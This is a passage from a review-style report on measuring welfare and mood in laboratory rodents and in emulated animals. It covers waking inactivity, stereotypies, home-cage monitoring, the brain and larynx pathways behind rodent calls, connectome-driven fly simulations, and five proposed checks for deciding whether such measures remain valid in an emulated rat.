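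Trevarthen and colleagues also counted immature neurons in the hippocampus, a brain region where some people with depression seem to produce fewer new neurons. Among the 29 mice whose housing hadn't changed and whose brains they could analyze, the more often a mouse was awake but inactive, the fewer immature neurons it tended to have in the upper part of the dentate gyrus, a section of the hippocampus (p = 0.043). They found no such relationship in the lower part, the only part where barren housing reduced the number of immature neurons. If one depression-like state caused both the inactivity and the loss of neurons, the link with inactivity and the effect of housing should probably appear in the same part. The researchers suggest that the lower part had too few immature neurons to show differences between mice, and describe the analysis as exploratory.

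Earlier studies found other links with depression, and each has a weakness:

- **Immobility in the forced swim test.** Fureix, Walker and colleagues, in *Stereotypic behaviour in standard non-enriched cages is an alternative to depression-like responses*, observed 122 female mice. Those that were inactive but awake more often tended to float motionless for longer (p = 0.052). MacLellan, Nazal and colleagues (2022), in *Waking inactivity as a welfare indicator in laboratory mice*, confirmed this for barren cages in a study of 90 females. But the swim test is a doubtful measure of despair, and some mice may simply tend to stay still in any situation.
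- **Weight and sleep.** In MacLellan and colleagues' study, mice that showed more of the behavior were heavier for their length, and some groups slept more. However, barren cages increased the behavior without making mice heavier, and in two of the three strains they made them lighter.
- **Response to an antidepressant.** Trevarthen and colleagues report that in their earlier work venlafaxine, an antidepressant, reduced the behavior about as well as enrichment did. It didn't prevent the increase after mice lost their enrichment. A drug could also make mice less still without improving their mood.
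- **Early stress.** Schmitt, Finnegan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the similarities between risk factors triggering depression in humans*, separated some pups from their mothers for three hours a day. Childhood adversity makes depression more likely in people, but the separation didn't increase the behavior in the 36 females they tested. It also didn't clearly change how the mothers behaved in the nest, so it may have been too mild.

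Barren housing increased the behavior in all these studies, though not in every strain. MacLellan and colleagues note that mice will push heavy weights to leave barren cages for enriched ones, so barren cages are unpleasant, judged by what animals work to avoid. Together, these findings are good evidence that the behavior indicates poor welfare in groups of female mice. The evidence that it indicates depression is much weaker, because MacLellan and colleagues couldn't rule out boredom, pain or anxiety.

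Rates also can't be compared between laboratories. MacLellan and colleagues recorded the behavior in 27% of observations in which C57BL/6 mice in barren cages were visible, more than ten times the rate in the 2025 study. They required only 3 seconds of stillness instead of 15, and their mice were older. The order of the strains differs between studies too. C57BL/6 mice showed more of the behavior than DBA/2 mice in the two Canadian studies, less in the 2025 study, and about the same in Schmitt and colleagues' study.

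Open eyes distinguish this state from sleep. MacLellan and colleagues scored a still mouse as asleep if its eyes were closed for at least 3 seconds, as inactive but awake if they were open, and as resting if the observer couldn't see them. *Impact of early locus coeruleus lesions* identifies sleep in rats from closed eyes, a sleeping posture and immobility together, criteria that other researchers have checked against brain recordings. A movement sensor detects only immobility, so an apparent rise in sleep during the dark phase could be a rise in waking inactivity. Electrodes would show that the mouse was awake, but that alone wouldn't distinguish waking inactivity from freezing in fear.

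A camera would need a clear view of the eyes, which is hard to get. Trevarthen, Resasco and colleagues (2024) analyzed more than 2,300 bouts in *An exploration of the postural, location- and social contact- related sub-characteristics* and found that most took place in the nest. A laboratory could try filming through the wall beside the nest or using transparent shelters, then compare the software's scores with a human observer's scores for the same mice.

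### Nests, burrows, wheels and stereotypies

Pain reduces nest building and burrowing, so both behaviors can help staff judge pain relief after surgery. The main confound for nest building is temperature. In a shared cage, staff also can't tell from the nest which mouse built it, so they could miss that one mouse has stopped building if a healthy cage mate continues. The main confound for burrowing is physical ability, since a mouse with a sore abdomen may want to dig but be unable to.

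Wheel running is easy to record for months. *Pathway-specific regulation of the paraventricular thalamic nucleus in depressive-like behavior* used it to identify "depressive-like episodes" in female mice living alone. These episodes are defined by the relative strength index, a formula from stock trading that compares recent rises with recent falls. The index must stay below 50 for at least seven days, including at least one below 30, and a reversed version of the index must meet the same criteria. This rules out a single day of reduced running, but it doesn't show why the mouse ran less. *Ferroptosis Inducers Combined with Copper Ionophores Aggravate Lung Cancer-Related Fatigue* interprets reduced running in mice as fatigue. Neither interpretation is reliable without a second measure that requires little effort, such as a choice between two equally accessible rewards. A wheel is also a form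 of enrichment, so installing one may improve the mood it is supposed to measure.

Stereotypies are repetitive, unvarying behaviors with no obvious goal or function, according to *The Effects of Different Feeding Routines on Welfare in Laboratory Mice*. A mouse may repeatedly bite the same cage bar, flip backward, or run the same route. In MacLellan and colleagues' study, DBA/2 mice in barren cages showed stereotypies in 24% of the observations in which they were visible, compared with only 1% for those in enriched cages. A high rate in a group is therefore a clear warning that its housing may be inadequate.

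Among Fureix and colleagues' mice in barren cages, those with fewer stereotypies were inactive but awake more often, which suggests that the two behaviors are alternative reactions to the same poor conditions. Having few stereotypies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a mouse is doing well. This is a serious problem for systems that record only movement, because if one mouse paces for hours while another lies still, their combined activity could look normal. Researchers would have to score both behaviors to see that neither mouse is doing well.

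Lewejohann and colleagues report from the 18-month study of an aging colony that some floor sensors can pick out stereotypies as long spikes in activity. The same editorial describes a mouse with an unusual activity spike that died suddenly, possibly from an epileptic seizure. A spike alone doesn't distinguish a stereotypy from a seizure, so someone needs to check the video before interpreting it.

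### Detecting illness and detecting mood

Several members of TEATIME, a European network founded to promote home-cage monitoring, assessed the technology's value for animal welfare in *Challenges and expectations on the use of automated home cage monitoring* (Tremoleda, Brønstad and colleagues, 2026). Their best evidence concerns illness. In mice with lung cancer, movement changed before body weight fell. In models of Huntington's disease, an inherited brain disorder, mice travelled and climbed less at night before they had obvious clinical signs. In a model of pancreatic cancer, wheel running reflected the cumulative effect of repeated injections better than clinical scoring did.

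Daily checks can easily miss such changes because staff usually do them in daylight, when mice are least active. Detecting the changes earlier lets a laboratory start treatment sooner, or end an experiment before the animal suffers more. But in these experiments the researchers knew which mice had the disease or had received the injections. Picking out one unexpectedly sick mouse among hundreds of healthy ones is harder, as the false-alarm calculation shows, and needs to be tested separately.

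None of these results shows how the mice felt, since breathlessness from a lung tumor or the loss of muscle control in Huntington's disease could reduce movement whatever the mouse's mood. To show that a feature reflects mood, researchers would have to change the mood of healthy animals and see the feature change even when general activity doesn't. The studies of mice that were inactive but awake come closest, since they altered the housing of healthy mice, but they relied on people to score the behavior and included only females.

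The evidence on good moods is weaker still. Tremoleda and colleagues say only that monitoring "might" help to characterize positive states, and they give no example of a system that has done so. Their caution matters because the network exists to promote the technology and has reason to claim more. A mouse with normal activity, feeding and sleep is probably not very ill, but it may still be bored.

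Tremoleda and colleagues want monitoring to complement inspection by people, not replace it. Current systems have trouble detecting subtle facial signs of pain and brief events such as seizures, especially in groups of similar-looking animals. *Advocating for automation in animal research* (2025), by TEATIME's welfare group, adds that home-cage systems rarely assess an animal's outward appearance, and that alerts depend on knowing the normal range of each measure. Staff should also regularly inspect cages without alerts, because otherwise nobody will know how many animals in trouble the system misses.

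## How an emulated animal's voice and movements are produced

A living rat's call begins in its forebrain and ends as a whistle in its larynx. Anyone who builds an emulated rat has to simulate or replace each step of that path, and of the path from its brain to its legs. Simulated flies already walk convincingly, but software outside the simulated brain produces much of that realism.

### Switching calls on and off

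Researchers have worked out most of the path from brain to call in mice. *Circuit and synaptic organization of forebrain-to-midbrain pathways that promote and suppress vocalization* (Michael, Goffinet and colleagues, 2020) describes how two groups of forebrain neurons control the neurons in the periaqueductal gray that gate ultrasonic calls. Neurons in the preoptic area, a part of the hypothalamus involved in courtship, promote calling, and neurons in the amygdala suppress it.

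The amygdala neurons inhibit the gate neurons directly. The preoptic neurons inhibit local cells that normally suppress the gate neurons, so preoptic activity lets the gate neurons produce calls.

The researchers made the preoptic neurons sensitive to light and switched them on in mice that were alone, with no sign of another mouse. Six of eight males and three of four females gave ultrasonic calls. The stimulation didn't seem pleasant. When the light came on in only one half of a box, the mice's average preference score for that half was 0.39, where 0.5 would mean no preference. When the researchers instead stimulated the endings of similar preoptic neurons in a reward-related region, the mice preferred the half of the box where it happened (0.59), but none of the four tested for calls gave any.

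Calling and reward can therefore each occur without the other in a mouse. Natural calls may still be informative, because the preoptic area normally responds to other animals rather than to a laser, but the information comes from whatever drives the preoptic neurons. An emulated mouse would call just as readily if a programmer fed random numbers into its gate for calling.

How long a bout of calling lasts also seems to depend on the forebrain. Calls began an average of 1.8 seconds after the preoptic stimulation and sometimes continued many seconds after it ended. In earlier work that stimulated the gate neurons directly, calls began after an average of 0.4 seconds and stopped when the light went off.

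Mice can also actively suppress their calls. Xiao, Michael and Mooney (2023) found in *Nested circuits mediate the decision to vocalize* that mice called less to a female when the cage contained a synthetic fox odor. The amygdala neurons that suppress calling responded more strongly to this odor than to a harmless one. They also became very active when two males fought, especially in the male under attack. Their activity did not change significantly when ordinary bouts of calling began or ended, so they seem to respond to threats rather than end each bout. The preoptic neurons inhibit them as well, so the drive to call acts on both the gate and the neurons that suppress it. An emulation without this part of the amygdala might keep calling in front of a predator.

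### The hindbrain and the breath

The command travels from the gate to the nucleus retroambiguus, a hindbrain region that coordinates the muscles that control the larynx and breathing. Veerakumar, Head and Krasnow (2023) identified about 160 neurons there that mice need for calling (*A brainstem circuit for phonation and volume control in mice*). Killing about 90% of these neurons almost silenced male mice, but they spent as much time with a female as before.

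Stimulating these neurons made even anesthetized mice vocalize, so the lower part of the path can produce sound in an animal that presumably feels nothing. Faster stimulation made the sounds louder but didn't consistently change their pitch, except that above a certain rate the sounds jumped from the audible range into ultrasound. Because their pattern followed the laser's pulses, the sounds didn't resemble natural calls, whose pattern must come from elsewhere in the brain.

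The same region takes part in squeaks, the audible sounds that mice make in distress. Ziobro, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Production of Mouse Ultrasonic Vocalizations and Distress Calls*, compared squeaks with ultrasonic calls by looking for Fos, a protein that neurons make after they have been active. Mice that had made ultrasonic calls had Fos throughout the region. Females that had squeaked while a male courted them had Fos in fewer neurons, mostly toward the rear of the region.

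In a second experiment, the researchers tagged the neurons active in one session and checked which were active in another session ten days later. When females gave ultrasonic calls both times, about 75% of the tagged neurons were active again. The overlap was significantly lower when they squeaked in one session and gave ultrasonic calls in the other. Ziobro and colleagues suggest that the region contains some neurons for ultrasonic calls, some for squeaks and some for both. Fos builds up too slowly to show what a neuron does during a single call, and squeaks of pain may involve different neurons from squeaks during courtship. Still, a simulation that reduced the region to one "vocalize" signal would probably lose the difference between a social call and a cry of distress.

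Breathing powers the call and helps shape it. MacDonald, Hebling and colleagues (2024), in *The breath shape controls intonation of mouse vocalizations*, recorded breathing and calls together in male mice that had smelled female urine. In most types of call, the pitch tended to rise and fall with the speed of the mouse's out-breath. The relationship was reversed in calls with a steadily rising pitch, as one would expect if the larynx was narrowing and restricting airflow.

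Recordings from the muscles of three mice showed that the diaphragm, which normally draws air in, briefly became active in the middle of breathing out. This quickly slowed the air and lowered the pitch. A group of brainstem neurons that generates this rhythm can produce seven of the ten standard types of mouse call. An emulated animal's voice therefore needs a simulation of breathing, including the circuits that interrupt it.

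### A whistle inside the larynx

Rats and mice make ultrasonic calls by whistling, not by vibrating their vocal folds as people do when they speak. Håkansson, Jiang and colleagues (2022) worked out the mechanism in *Aerodynamics and motor control of ultrasonic vocalizations for social communication*. The vocal folds close, leaving a small gap behind them. Air from the lungs shoots through the gap as a narrow jet and strikes the inner wall of the larynx. Small disturbances travel along the jet to the wall, and sound waves travel back and reinforce the disturbances at certain frequencies.

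The researchers tested this explanation by blowing air through larynges from dead rats. All ten whistled when the vocal folds were closed, but only one did when they were open. In two rival explanations, the whistle depends on a small pouch in the larynx or the edge beside it. When the researchers plugged the pouch with an aluminum ball, six of seven rat larynges and all six mouse larynges still whistled.

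The pitch follows from a short formula:

*f* = *n* × *u*/*x*

Here *u* is the speed of the jet, *x* is the distance from the gap to the wall, and *n* is a whole number that identifies the mode, one of several stable ways the jet can whistle. In a computer simulation of one rat's larynx, the jet travelled 0.76 mm at 36.5 meters per second. In the first mode (*n* = 1), this gives 36.5/0.00076 ≈ 48,000 Hz, or 48 kHz, a typical frequency for a rat's "50 kHz" calls.

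The brain partly controls both quantities. The breathing muscles set the pressure behind the jet, which largely determines its speed, and a muscle of the larynx changes the distance to the wall. Anatomy also affects pitch. In Håkansson and colleagues' model, changing the distance by 180 micrometers, or 20%, shifted the pitch by about 10 kHz while the muscle commands stayed the same. A rat with a 20% longer path could therefore make a 29 kHz call where another would make a 35 kHz call (35/1.2 ≈ 29). Under Wöhr and Schwarting's limits, the lower call would fall outside the 50 kHz class even if the two rats' brains did not differ.

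Some features that researchers use to classify calls may not come from the brain. The pitch of a step call jumps within milliseconds, with no matching change in the laryngeal muscles or the air pressure. In the model, these jumps are switches between modes. Different combinations of muscle activity can also produce the same pitch, so researchers can't infer the brain's command to the muscles from the sound alone.

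### What a simulated voice must contain

The whistle settles much faster than the muscles can move, so a simulation can apply the formula at each moment instead of calculating the airflow in detail. It also needs rules for when the jet is stable enough to whistle. For a call to emerge from the emulated brain, the simulation must include the forebrain inputs, the gate, the hindbrain region, the breathing circuits, the motor neurons, the muscles, and a larynx of the right shape.

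Håkansson and colleagues' model covers only the last part of this chain, from muscle activity to sound. It reproduces 22 kHz calls and several kinds of 50 kHz call. The researchers write that connecting it to motor neurons would require more complex models and more data on how those neurons drive the muscles. Most studies of the brain's part of the chain used mice, and their findings may not apply to the rat's 22 kHz call.

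A programmer can avoid these difficulties by playing a stored call whenever certain neurons fire. What the sound can then reveal depends on where the program takes over:

| Where the program takes over | What the simulated brain still determines | What the programmer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| At the gate in the periaqueductal gray | When calls occur and how long calling lasts | Loudness, pitch and type of call |
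| At the hindbrain region | Also loudness, and whether the sound is a squeak or an ultrasonic call | Most of the pitch pattern |
| At the motor neurons, with a model of the muscles and larynx | Also pitch and its changes within a call | Muscle strength and the shape of the larynx |

If a program plays a recorded trill every time the gate neurons fire, all of the emulated rat's calls will be trills, and 100% of them will be frequency-modulated whatever state the rat is in. The call rate could still be informative if the forebrain inputs are right. This rat would probably sound more natural to a listener than one with a crude simulated larynx, even though its calls would carry less information.

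### Eon's virtual fly

Programs can take over from the brain in movement as well. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco, announced that it had "uploaded" a fly brain. It released a video in which a virtual fly walks toward food, stops to clean itself, walks on and eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the system repeats four steps:

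1. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons. For example, sugar activates taste neurons, and virtual dust activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. The activity spreads through a model of the brain with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Each neuron adds up its inputs, gradually loses what it has accumulated, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The connections come from a connectome, a wiring diagram of a real fly's brain.
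3. Software reads a few of the descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain toward the body. Some steer the fly, others set its forward speed or start grooming. A motor neuron triggers feeding.
4. Controllers convert these signals into movements of a simulated body with 87 joints, which changes what the fly senses next.

The brain and the body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. The company notes that this may be too slow for some behaviors. It would be too slow for a rat's voice, because a trill can rise and fall three times in 30 milliseconds, and the larynx would receive only about two commands in that time.

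The model brain influences the fly's direction and speed, but walking controllers trained to imitate real flies coordinate its six legs. Eon compares the descending neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, from which an observer can predict the car's path without simulating the engine. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but Eon uses only a few, and its staff chose by hand how strongly those affect the body. The model also processes what the fly sees, but this has little effect on the fly's behavior so far.

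The model's most important limitation for studying mood is that it largely lacks internal state, learning and hormonal changes, as the company acknowledges. A living fly reacts differently to the same taste depending on whether it is hungry, aroused or ready to mate. The model has little that could sustain such states, or a mood, so if the virtual fly walked slowly, the cause would most likely be its sensory input or its controller.

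Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that the fly is not "a full blown copy". Other demonstrations are more limited. A newer connectome inspired hobbyists to make virtual flies play video games, and Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined how they worked. The Beat Saber fly had trained on a single piece of music, made little use of what it saw, and couldn't play other pieces.

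### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Brunton and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, showed that realistic walking proves little about the model nervous system behind it. They connected a simulated fly body to the connectome of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons and no legs. The worm network stayed fixed, while a separate artificial network learned to translate its activity into leg movements. This second network was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewarded it for moving like a real fly, and the simulated body came to walk like one.

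If a worm's wiring can drive realistic fly walking, realistic walking isn't evidence that a simulation contains a working fly brain, because the trained network can supply whatever the brain model lacks. Similarly, a controller trained on videos of playful rats might make almost any brain model look playful. The experiment shows that we can't judge from movement whether a simulation's brain model is useful, but it doesn't prove that every such model is useless.

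The journal *eLife* published three reviews of the work in August 2026. The reviewers agreed with the warning but had several reservations:

- **No comparison network.** Brunton and colleagues write that a randomly connected network could have done the worm's job equally well, but they didn't try one. A reviewer asked them to test random and shuffled networks.
- **Rhythm.** Worms crawl by bending rhythmically, and walking is rhythmic too. The trained network may have found a real rhythm in the worm's wiring and passed it to the legs, in which case the result isn't scientifically meaningless. The trick might fail for behavior such as finding the way by sight.
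- **No test for a bad model.** Everyone knew beforehand that a worm's brain doesn't belong in a fly. A reviewer asked how the researchers could have detected a useless model if they had started with a fly's brain.
- **Too broad a lesson.** Some readers might dismiss all trained models of animals, which Brunton and colleagues don't recommend.

The most serious gap is the missing comparison with random networks, because without it nobody knows what the worm network contributed. But neither result would weaken the main point. If random networks produced equally good walking, the worm's wiring would be irrelevant to it. If they produced worse walking, the worm's wiring would have helped, but it would still not be fly wiring.

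### What trained models can show

Training a model to move is defensible because animals also tune their movements as they develop and learn. Training can also stand in for information that a connectome doesn't record, namely the strength of each connection and the electrical properties of each neuron. The connectome's wiring may in turn make training easier. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a network wired like a fly's brain to move a simulated fly, and it needed less training than the networks they compared it with.

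A stronger defense is to test a model on something it wasn't trained to match. Aldarondo and colleagues did this in *A virtual rodent predicts the structure of neural activity across behaviours* (2024). They trained an artificial network to move a simulated rat body so that it copied the recorded movements of real rats. Activity inside the network predicted activity in two movement-related regions of the rats' brains, the motor cortex and part of the striatum, better than any feature of the rats' movements did.

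The network was trained only on movements, so this match is evidence that it works somewhat like those brain regions. Aldarondo and colleagues think that the network and the regions both calculate the forces needed to produce an intended movement. This comparison also answers the reviewer's question about how to detect a bad model, since a network could copy the movements well and still fail to predict the brain activity.

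However, this evidence is about the control of movement, not mood. The network isn't wired like a rat's brain, and it copies movements it is given instead of deciding what to do. If the recorded rat was listless, the virtual rat will move listlessly too, even though nothing in its network corresponds to a low mood. A later toolkit, MIMIC-MJX, lets researchers train similar controllers for other animals' bodies. Brunton and colleagues used it to build the sphinx, which is deliberately absurd, so a model built this way isn't necessarily informative.

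### Running the wiring without training

Another approach is to produce movement without any trained components. Eon's emulated fly has a brain but no nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so it lacks most of the circuits that move its legs. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* reported the first adult fly connectome that includes both the brain and the nerve cord. Researchers can use it to trace a signal from the sense organs to the motor neurons.

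Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned this connectome into a network of about 172,000 simple neurons and left all its settings at previously published values. In a simulated body, the fly reached 95% of the odor sources in nine arenas. It reached 18% when the researchers shuffled which neurons connected to which, and 2% when they replayed a successful fly's leg commands from a slightly different starting direction without letting it respond to what it sensed.

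In the interface between network and body, Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand the rule that turned the fly toward or away from the side with more odor. The network supplied a number they call valence, which is the balance between neurons that favor approach and neurons that favor avoidance. Valence set the direction and strength of the turn. The fly's navigation is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the wiring produces the behavior, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiments don't show that the connectome computes the turn itself.

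Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt the system to find out how much the rule contributed. With the rule switched off, the intact fly did no better than a random walk. The table shows how many of 32 sources the flies reached with the rule on:

| Valence | Intact network | Shuffled network | Odor-learning region removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated from the network | 22.8 | 6.2 | 2.7 |
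| Fixed at +1 | 23.5 | 22.9 | 24.8 |

Once the valence was fixed, the wiring made almost no difference, so it mattered only because it set that number. The rebuilt fly performed worse than the original, partly because Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description, but the pattern is clear.

Even one number can be useful if it reflects the animal's state and the interface reads it correctly. Minnick and colleagues trained their fly to avoid an odor by weakening certain connections in its brain whenever it smelled the odor. None of the 20 trained flies then reached the odor's source. When the researchers instead calculated valence as the total activity of the same output neurons, all 20 flies still reached the source after the same kind of training.

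Muñoz Arias also ran the connectomes of a female and a male fly without the odor rule, to test what they could do alone. Both resisted when something pushed a leg, and this reflex persisted in 39 of 40 tests with different simulated muscles and motors. Neither fly could coordinate six legs or stay stable in the air without an added controller. With a walking controller, the female's connectome moved the body at 11.1 mm a second using simple motors, but at only 4.6 mm a second using more realistic muscles. This change alone might make the fly seem lethargic to someone measuring its activity.

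### How far mouse emulation has come

Emulations of mice are much less advanced than emulations of flies. Brunton and colleagues describe the fly as the only legged animal with nearly complete connectomes of the brain and nerve cord. The largest detailed map of mouse brain wiring that the MICrONS project published in 2025 covers about one cubic millimeter of the visual cortex, while a whole mouse brain occupies several hundred.

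Researchers can simulate much more of a mouse's brain if they estimate the wiring instead of tracing it. In November 2025, the Allen Institute in Seattle and researchers in Japan announced a simulation of a mouse's entire cortex, with about 9 million neurons and 26 billion connections, on the supercomputer Fugaku. The simulation had no body and left out the hypothalamus, the periaqueductal gray and the hindbrain, so it contained none of the circuits that start a call, allow it to proceed, or control breathing and the larynx.

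## Checking which measures still work in an emulated animal

No emulated mammal exists, so no one has recorded calls, play, sleep or home-cage behavior from one. Any judgement about which measures would still work is an inference from living rats and mice and from simulated flies. The flies are useful mainly because their builders have already produced behavior that looked right for the wrong reasons, and have found ways to detect it. Five checks can help detect the same problem in an emulated rat or mouse. They should be run in order, because the early ones take little work and only the last could distress the animal.

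### Check 1: list what is emulated

*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation rather than an emulation if it matches an animal's outputs without the same internal causes. Its example is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it would probably make one up.

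A virtual rat could be part emulation and part simulation. Researchers should therefore label every link between the senses and the recorded signal as emulated, written by hand or trained to imitate real animals. The Eon fly has links of all three kinds. For his flies, Muñoz Arias kept a register of about 150 assumptions, with the source of each and a way to test it. He also made sure that every added controller could be switched off.

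The list should also include what is missing. Minnick and colleagues left out spontaneous activity and neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how whole groups of neurons respond. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, most brain models leave out neuromodulators. A model can walk without them, but Brudzynski attributes the rat's two main kinds of call to dopamine and acetylcholine. If an emulated rat without dopamine made 50 kHz calls, they would not have their usual cause.

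Sometimes the list settles the matter. If a hand-written rule triggers the calls, the other checks are unnecessary.

### Check 2: swap the body controller

The next step is to run the same brain with a different body controller. When Muñoz Arias gave his flies four kinds of artificial muscle or motor, their response to a turning visual pattern changed by no more than about 11 degrees, roughly as much as it varied between repeated runs. But their walking speed more than doubled from the slowest kind to the fastest, so the steering came from the brain model and the speed from the muscles or motors. A good mood measure, like the steering, should change little when the controller changes. If an emulated rat seems lively with one controller and listless with another, its activity is a poor measure of its mood.

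Controllers trained on the same videos may share the same bias, so at least one should be trained on different data. Researchers should also run each controller with random signals in place of the brain's output. If the body still appears to play, the controller is producing that behavior.

Another useful control replays the brain's commands from an earlier run, with sensory input disconnected. One of Muñoz Arias's flies, which had no hand-written odor rule, reached 5.0 odor sources on average, more than a random walk would. But a replay reached 4.4, and the difference between the fly and its replay could easily be due to chance. The fly did better than a random walk because of the shape of its path, not because it could smell. Similarly, if an emulated rat wrestles just as well when it can't feel its partner, it isn't responding to the partner.

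The simulation's time step needs checking too. In one motor-driven fly, steps of 0.1 ms caused a numerical error that looked like sideways drift. Repeating a few runs with shorter steps would catch such errors.

### Check 3: scramble the wiring

If a signal depends on the brain's wiring, it should weaken or disappear when researchers shuffle the connections. Suppose that an emulated rat appears to play in 95% of runs with its real wiring and in 90% of runs with scrambled wiring. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a run with play favors the real wiring:

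0.95/0.90 ≈ 1.06

If play appears in 95% of runs with real wiring and 90% of runs with scrambled wiring, seeing play is almost no evidence that a run used the real wiring. It raises the probability from 50% to only 51%. More runs wouldn't change this. With 5,000 runs of each kind, the difference would be highly significant statistically, but play would still occur nearly as often with scrambled wiring.

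The ratio also depends on what counts as success. Minnick and colleagues' intact flies reached every odor source in their arena in 161 of 180 runs, and flies with rewired brains did so in 2 of 180, a ratio of about 80. Intact flies reached at least one source in all 180 runs, and rewired flies did so in 88, a ratio of about 2. Researchers should therefore choose the criterion before they see the results.

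Before testing 15 pathways outside the body, Minnick and colleagues wrote down the behavior they expected. Seven pathways carried a signal, lost it under rewiring and matched the behavior known from living flies. An eighth neuron, which they expected to make the fly walk forward, reduced leg activity instead. The same neuron can also cause freezing in living flies, but they didn't count the result as a success because they had predicted forward walking. Predictions about play also need to be written down beforehand, since both good and bad conditions can increase play.

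Comparing an intact network with a scrambled one can be too easy a test, because scrambling can silence much of the network. It left the mushroom body, which flies use to learn about odors, with 2% of its neurons active instead of 77%. If the intact network does better than a nearly silent one, that shows only that the behavior needs some activity. When Muñoz Arias adjusted for each network's output level in his male fly, the scrambled network reached more sources than the intact one (23.6 against 19.7).

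Milder shuffles help show which features of the wiring matter. Muñoz Arias shuffled connections across the whole nervous system, within broad classes of neuron, or within single cell types, and separately shuffled only the number of synapses in each connection. Sugar normally activates a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts. This neuron kept firing after the shuffle within cell types, but it fell silent after the two broader shuffles and nearly silent when only synapse numbers were shuffled. Animals of the same species also differ in exactly which cells connect, so a mood signal that persisted after a shuffle within cell types could still be genuine, while one that persisted after a shuffle of the whole nervous system almost certainly wouldn't be.

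One scrambled network isn't enough for a comparison. Even with five, the real network has a 2 in 6 chance of giving the highest or lowest score if the wiring makes no difference. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 39 scrambled networks (2/40). Some models learn their connection strengths through training, as did the network that Jin and colleagues wired like a fly's brain. Researchers should train the scrambled versions of such a model for just as long, because otherwise they would be comparing a trained network with one damaged by scrambling.

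### Check 4: compare with the living animal

An emulated animal can behave correctly even when its neural activity is unrealistic. Minnick and colleagues' emulated fly reached 95% of the odor sources, but each odor activated 68% of the neurons that represent odors in its mushroom body, compared with 5% to 10% in a living fly. Reducing one class of connections to 15% of their original strength lowered the typical share to about 7%.

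The uncorrected network's activity could also be mistaken for a mood. A weak input switched on this widespread activity, which continued after the input stopped. Mood researchers look for states that outlast their causes, but this one came from connections that were too strong. Finding that error required recordings from living flies.

*Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) recommends comparing an emulation with the original in both neural activity and behavior. The emulation should match the original rather than score as high as possible, so an emulation of a person with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. By the same logic, if an emulated Wistar-Kyoto rat played as much as an emulated Wistar rat, something would be wrong with the emulation, because real Wistar-Kyoto rats play less.

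Some of the necessary recordings already exist for rats. An emulated rat should have the play-related cells that Gloveli and colleagues found in the lateral periaqueductal gray, and these cells should show the same drop in firing as in real rats when the animal is on a bright, raised platform. A match would be good evidence only if the builders hadn't used those recordings to adjust the model.

Such comparisons will cover little of the brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once, and that the largest mouse recordings reach about a million neurons, roughly 1% of the brain. They add that several different models often fit the same recordings, so researchers also need to disturb the brain and see whether the emulation reacts in the same way. Drugs would be a good way to do this when testing a mood measure. An emulated rat with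 working opioid receptors should play more on morphine and less on naloxone, as living rats do.

### Check 5: begin with a reward

It makes sense to try to change the animal's mood only after these checks. Under Sandberg's principle of assuming the most, researchers should treat an emulated rat as if it could suffer, so they should start with something a living rat would work for, such as tickling or a playmate.

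This test has better controls in an emulated rat than in a living one. Researchers can save the rat's state, run it twice from the same moment, and tickle it in one run while keeping the hand still in the other. Both runs start with the same rat, so the large differences in call rate between individuals don't affect the comparison. A third run with a surprising but harmless sound would help separate valence from arousal.

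If the reward doesn't change the measure, the measure may be useless or may respond only to bad states. The mildest way to test this is to withhold a treat the rat expects, since Paul and Mendl place the loss of a reward among bad states with low arousal. Simulating a foot shock would be hard to justify, particularly if the earlier checks had failed.

Tests that use learning also need a control in which the reward or punishment is given apart from the cue. After Minnick and colleagues paired an odor with a punishment signal, none of their 20 flies reached the odor's source. But flies that received the punishment signal without the odor avoided the source too, so the avoidance couldn't be attributed to learning. After the researchers corrected the odor activity, all 20 flies that received the punishment signal without the odor reached the source, while those trained with the odor still avoided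 it. An affective bias test in an emulated rat should therefore include rewards given apart from the cue.

### What each measure would need

The verdicts in this table are inferences. They assume that the emulation passes the five checks.

| Measure | What the emulation must include | Where to read it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat calls | Forebrain inputs and midbrain gate; also breathing and larynx for pitch | Gate, or simulated sound | Timing at the gate is usable; judging valence needs the type of call |
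| Response to tickling | The call pathway, touch on the trunk, learning | Rise in calling compared with a motionless hand | Best test of enjoyment in an emulated rat |
| Social play | A responsive partner, touch, a body that can wrestle | Approaches and responses to the partner | Weak until the body and partner are realistic |
| Sleep | Brainstem and hypothalamic circuits, neuromodulators, a daily clock | Simulated neurons | Easiest to read, but shows disturbance better than mood |
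| Home-cage activity | Hunger, temperature, a daily clock, a realistic cage | Movement commands | Least trustworthy |
| Inactive but awake | Sleep-wake circuits and a reason to move | Neurons that show waking, without movement commands | Promising in mice |

If an emulated rat has no larynx, researchers can record the neurons in the periaqueductal gray that gate calling. These recordings would show when the rat would call but probably not which type of call it would make, so on their own they are a poor guide to valence.

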